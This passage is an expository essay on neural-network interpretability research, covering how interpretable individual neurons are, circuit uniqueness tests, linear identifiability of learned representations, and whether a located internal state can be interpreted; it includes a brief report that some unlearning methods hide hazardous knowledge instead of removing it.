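In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this pessimism was mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. By contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

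Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it, and on what we count as one thing. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things, but its training history makes them look like one.

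In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's colleagues gave more detailed evidence from another model. They wrote a short description of each neuron they studied and gave it to another language model, which acted as a judge. Using the description, the judge could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentioned cars and one that mentioned road vehicles would probably both do well, and choosing between them would require testing passages about buses.

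Most such descriptions concern what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron contributes. In a language model, an active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that the model uses to choose the next word. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

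So a neuron can seem to respond to unrelated inputs yet have a consistent effect on the output. Whether the neuron represents "John" depends on whether a state's content comes from what triggers it or from how the rest of the system uses it. Function-based theories of what the frog represents disagree over roughly the same question.

An explanation can involve many neurons even when each one is clear. Shone and Dunlap found that getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost as good. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000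 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate.

Readable neurons can still reveal something that behaviour does not. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. A model that has forgotten a fact and one that has only stopped stating it may give the same answers in a test. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, and examining neurons helped to show how.

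### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. When the researchers remove a group of 18 neurons related to the film, the model answers "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

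The group clearly matters, but it is unclear whether ten of the neurons, or a different ten, would have been enough. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, answered such questions for smaller models by choosing groups of twelve neurons and testing all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each group, including the empty one.

Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose a country's capital from two options and measured the model's margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the alternative's. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random ones had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were close to additive, and the group had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on new ones. By the usual standards, Yavuz had found a group of neurons for recalling capitals.

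Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their activations from questions about other capitals. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, for example, values from a question about another city should have disrupted the answer. The margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needed this signal, but the signal didn't indicate which question the model was answering. Similarly, cutting the loan box's power supply would change its decisions, even though the power supply carries no information about the applicant.

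The other study used two-step questions like the riddle, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Yavuz recorded the activations of twelve neurons while the model processed only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"), then copied them in while it processed the full question. If the neurons help the model get from Simba to Scar, this should push it back to Simba. The table covers the chains of questions each model could answer before the activations were copied in.

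| Model | Chains where patching all twelve neurons changed the preferred answer | Of those, chains where two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Patching random neurons never changed the preferred answer. The selected groups had much weaker effects on other chains, so they were specific to their question, unlike the neurons in the capitals study. But part of their effect came from disruption alone, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin considerably.

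Separate subsets were more common when the model's answer led by a smaller margin. They existed in 13 of 15 chains with a margin below 4, but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this is only suggestive, but we might expect the pattern from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of twelve neurons can shift the margin by one point. If the model's answer leads by three points, any four neurons can overturn it, and twelve neurons contain three separate groups of four. If it leads by seven points, eight neurons are needed, and any two groups of eight must share at least four.

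In the arithmetic example there is only one mechanism, in which every neuron contributes a little, so no particular four neurons are responsible for the result. Yavuz found that the real effects were also roughly additive. The separate subsets are therefore good evidence against calling any one of them *the* circuit, but weaker evidence that the model has two rival mechanisms. The subsets also come from twelve neurons that Yavuz had already selected, in models far smaller than the one in the original demonstration.

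Yavuz recommends that researchers who report such a group also replace its activations with those from similar questions, report how small a subset is enough, and state the original margin.

### What output probabilities determine

In some networks, the outputs alone determine much about one internal state. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this for a family of models that includes many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

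A network in this family turns each input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is its final internal representation. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, f(x) · g(y), and the probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. If we compare two outputs, y₁ and y₀, the sum cancels, which leaves

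log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) · f(x).

The left side depends only on the output probabilities, which an observer can see. Now compare M outputs in turn with y₀. Let r(x) be the list of M log ratios, and let L be the matrix whose rows are the differences between g for each output and g(y₀). Then

L f(x) = r(x).

If another network gives the same probabilities for every input, its own matrix and representation satisfy L′f′(x) = r(x), with the same r(x). As long as both matrices are invertible,

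f′(x) = L′⁻¹L f(x).

The two representations differ only by a linear transformation, which replaces each number in the list with a weighted sum of all of them. This requires the matrices to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, where M is how many numbers the representation contains. Language models easily have that many. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible output tokens, while its representation has a few thousand numbers at most.

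Suppose a loan box represents each applicant with two numbers and can approve an application, refer it to a manager or refuse it. For one applicant, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The log ratio of approval to refusal is then log 6 ≈ 1.79, and that of referral to refusal is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The two numbers the box holds for that applicant must be a linear recoding of these log ratios, and the same recoding must work for every other applicant.

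A linear recoding preserves some important properties. If a weighted sum of the numbers in one network's final state gives an applicant's income, some weighted sum of the numbers in the other's does too. An observer could therefore test whether the final state represents income in this form without looking inside the network. But the recoding doesn't preserve the roles of individual neurons, so income may have its own neuron in one network and be spread across the whole final state in the other. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, so two networks can reach the same representation through quite different steps. Méloux and colleagues' results concern those steps, so the theorem doesn't conflict with them.

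The theorem requires the probabilities to match exactly, and those of two trained networks rarely do. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that networks with nearly equal probabilities can have very different representations.

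The trouble comes from unlikely outputs. Suppose two networks look at a photograph of a dog.

| Network | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9998 | 0.00019 | 0.00001 |
| Second | 0.9998 | 0.00001 | 0.00019 |

The two networks' output distributions are almost identical by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.0005. This measure weights each output by its probability, so unlikely outputs barely affect it. But the theorem relies on log ratios of probabilities, and these differ greatly, since the first network rates a cat 19 times as likely as a truck and the second does the reverse. Nielsen and colleagues use this difference to build pairs of networks whose divergence shrinks towards zero as the networks become more confident, although no linear transformation ever connects their representations.

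This also happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that some with about equal performance had substantially different representations. They then defined another distance between networks, based on how the log ratios vary, and proved that networks close by that measure must have similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

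Using these results therefore requires accurate probabilities for outputs that almost never occur. An observer who sees only the box's answers has to estimate those probabilities by asking repeatedly, and the first network would answer "truck" about once in 100,000 tries.

### Finding a state and saying what it represents

Even if researchers agreed on one circuit, they could know where a state is, when it is active and what happens when they change it, and still not know what it represents. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish locating and testing a state (experimental identification) from working out what it represents (semantic interpretation). They argue that researchers can complete the first without the second, and that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

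Most current methods would tend to miss such distinctions. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and researchers usually label them with familiar concepts such as truth, sentiment or refusal. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue. If a network separated the two but a researcher had labelled both "blue", the probe might find blue without revealing the distinction.

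Pierucci and colleagues also argue formally that an idealised network has more possible properties of its internal states than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. They accept that this doesn't show that any trained model uses such a property. A real computer also has a finite number of states, so a complete list could in principle describe any property of them, though it might be far too long to use. A more convincing, practical worry is that a state may have a description that no person could grasp.

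It can be hard to tell whether a system represents even a familiar concept. An auditor who finds the wire that carries B in the loan box can cut it, switch it on for people without homes, and predict every decision that follows. These interventions show that the box uses the wire, but not whether the wire represents owning a home or owing property tax, since every home-owner and nobody else owes that tax.

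An auditor who holds a function-based theory of content would want to know why the wire was put in. If the lender built the box before the tax existed, the wire can't have been put in to detect people who owe the tax, which favours the reading that it represents home ownership. The auditor would have to learn when the box was built from the lender's files, because two boxes with identical wiring could have different histories.
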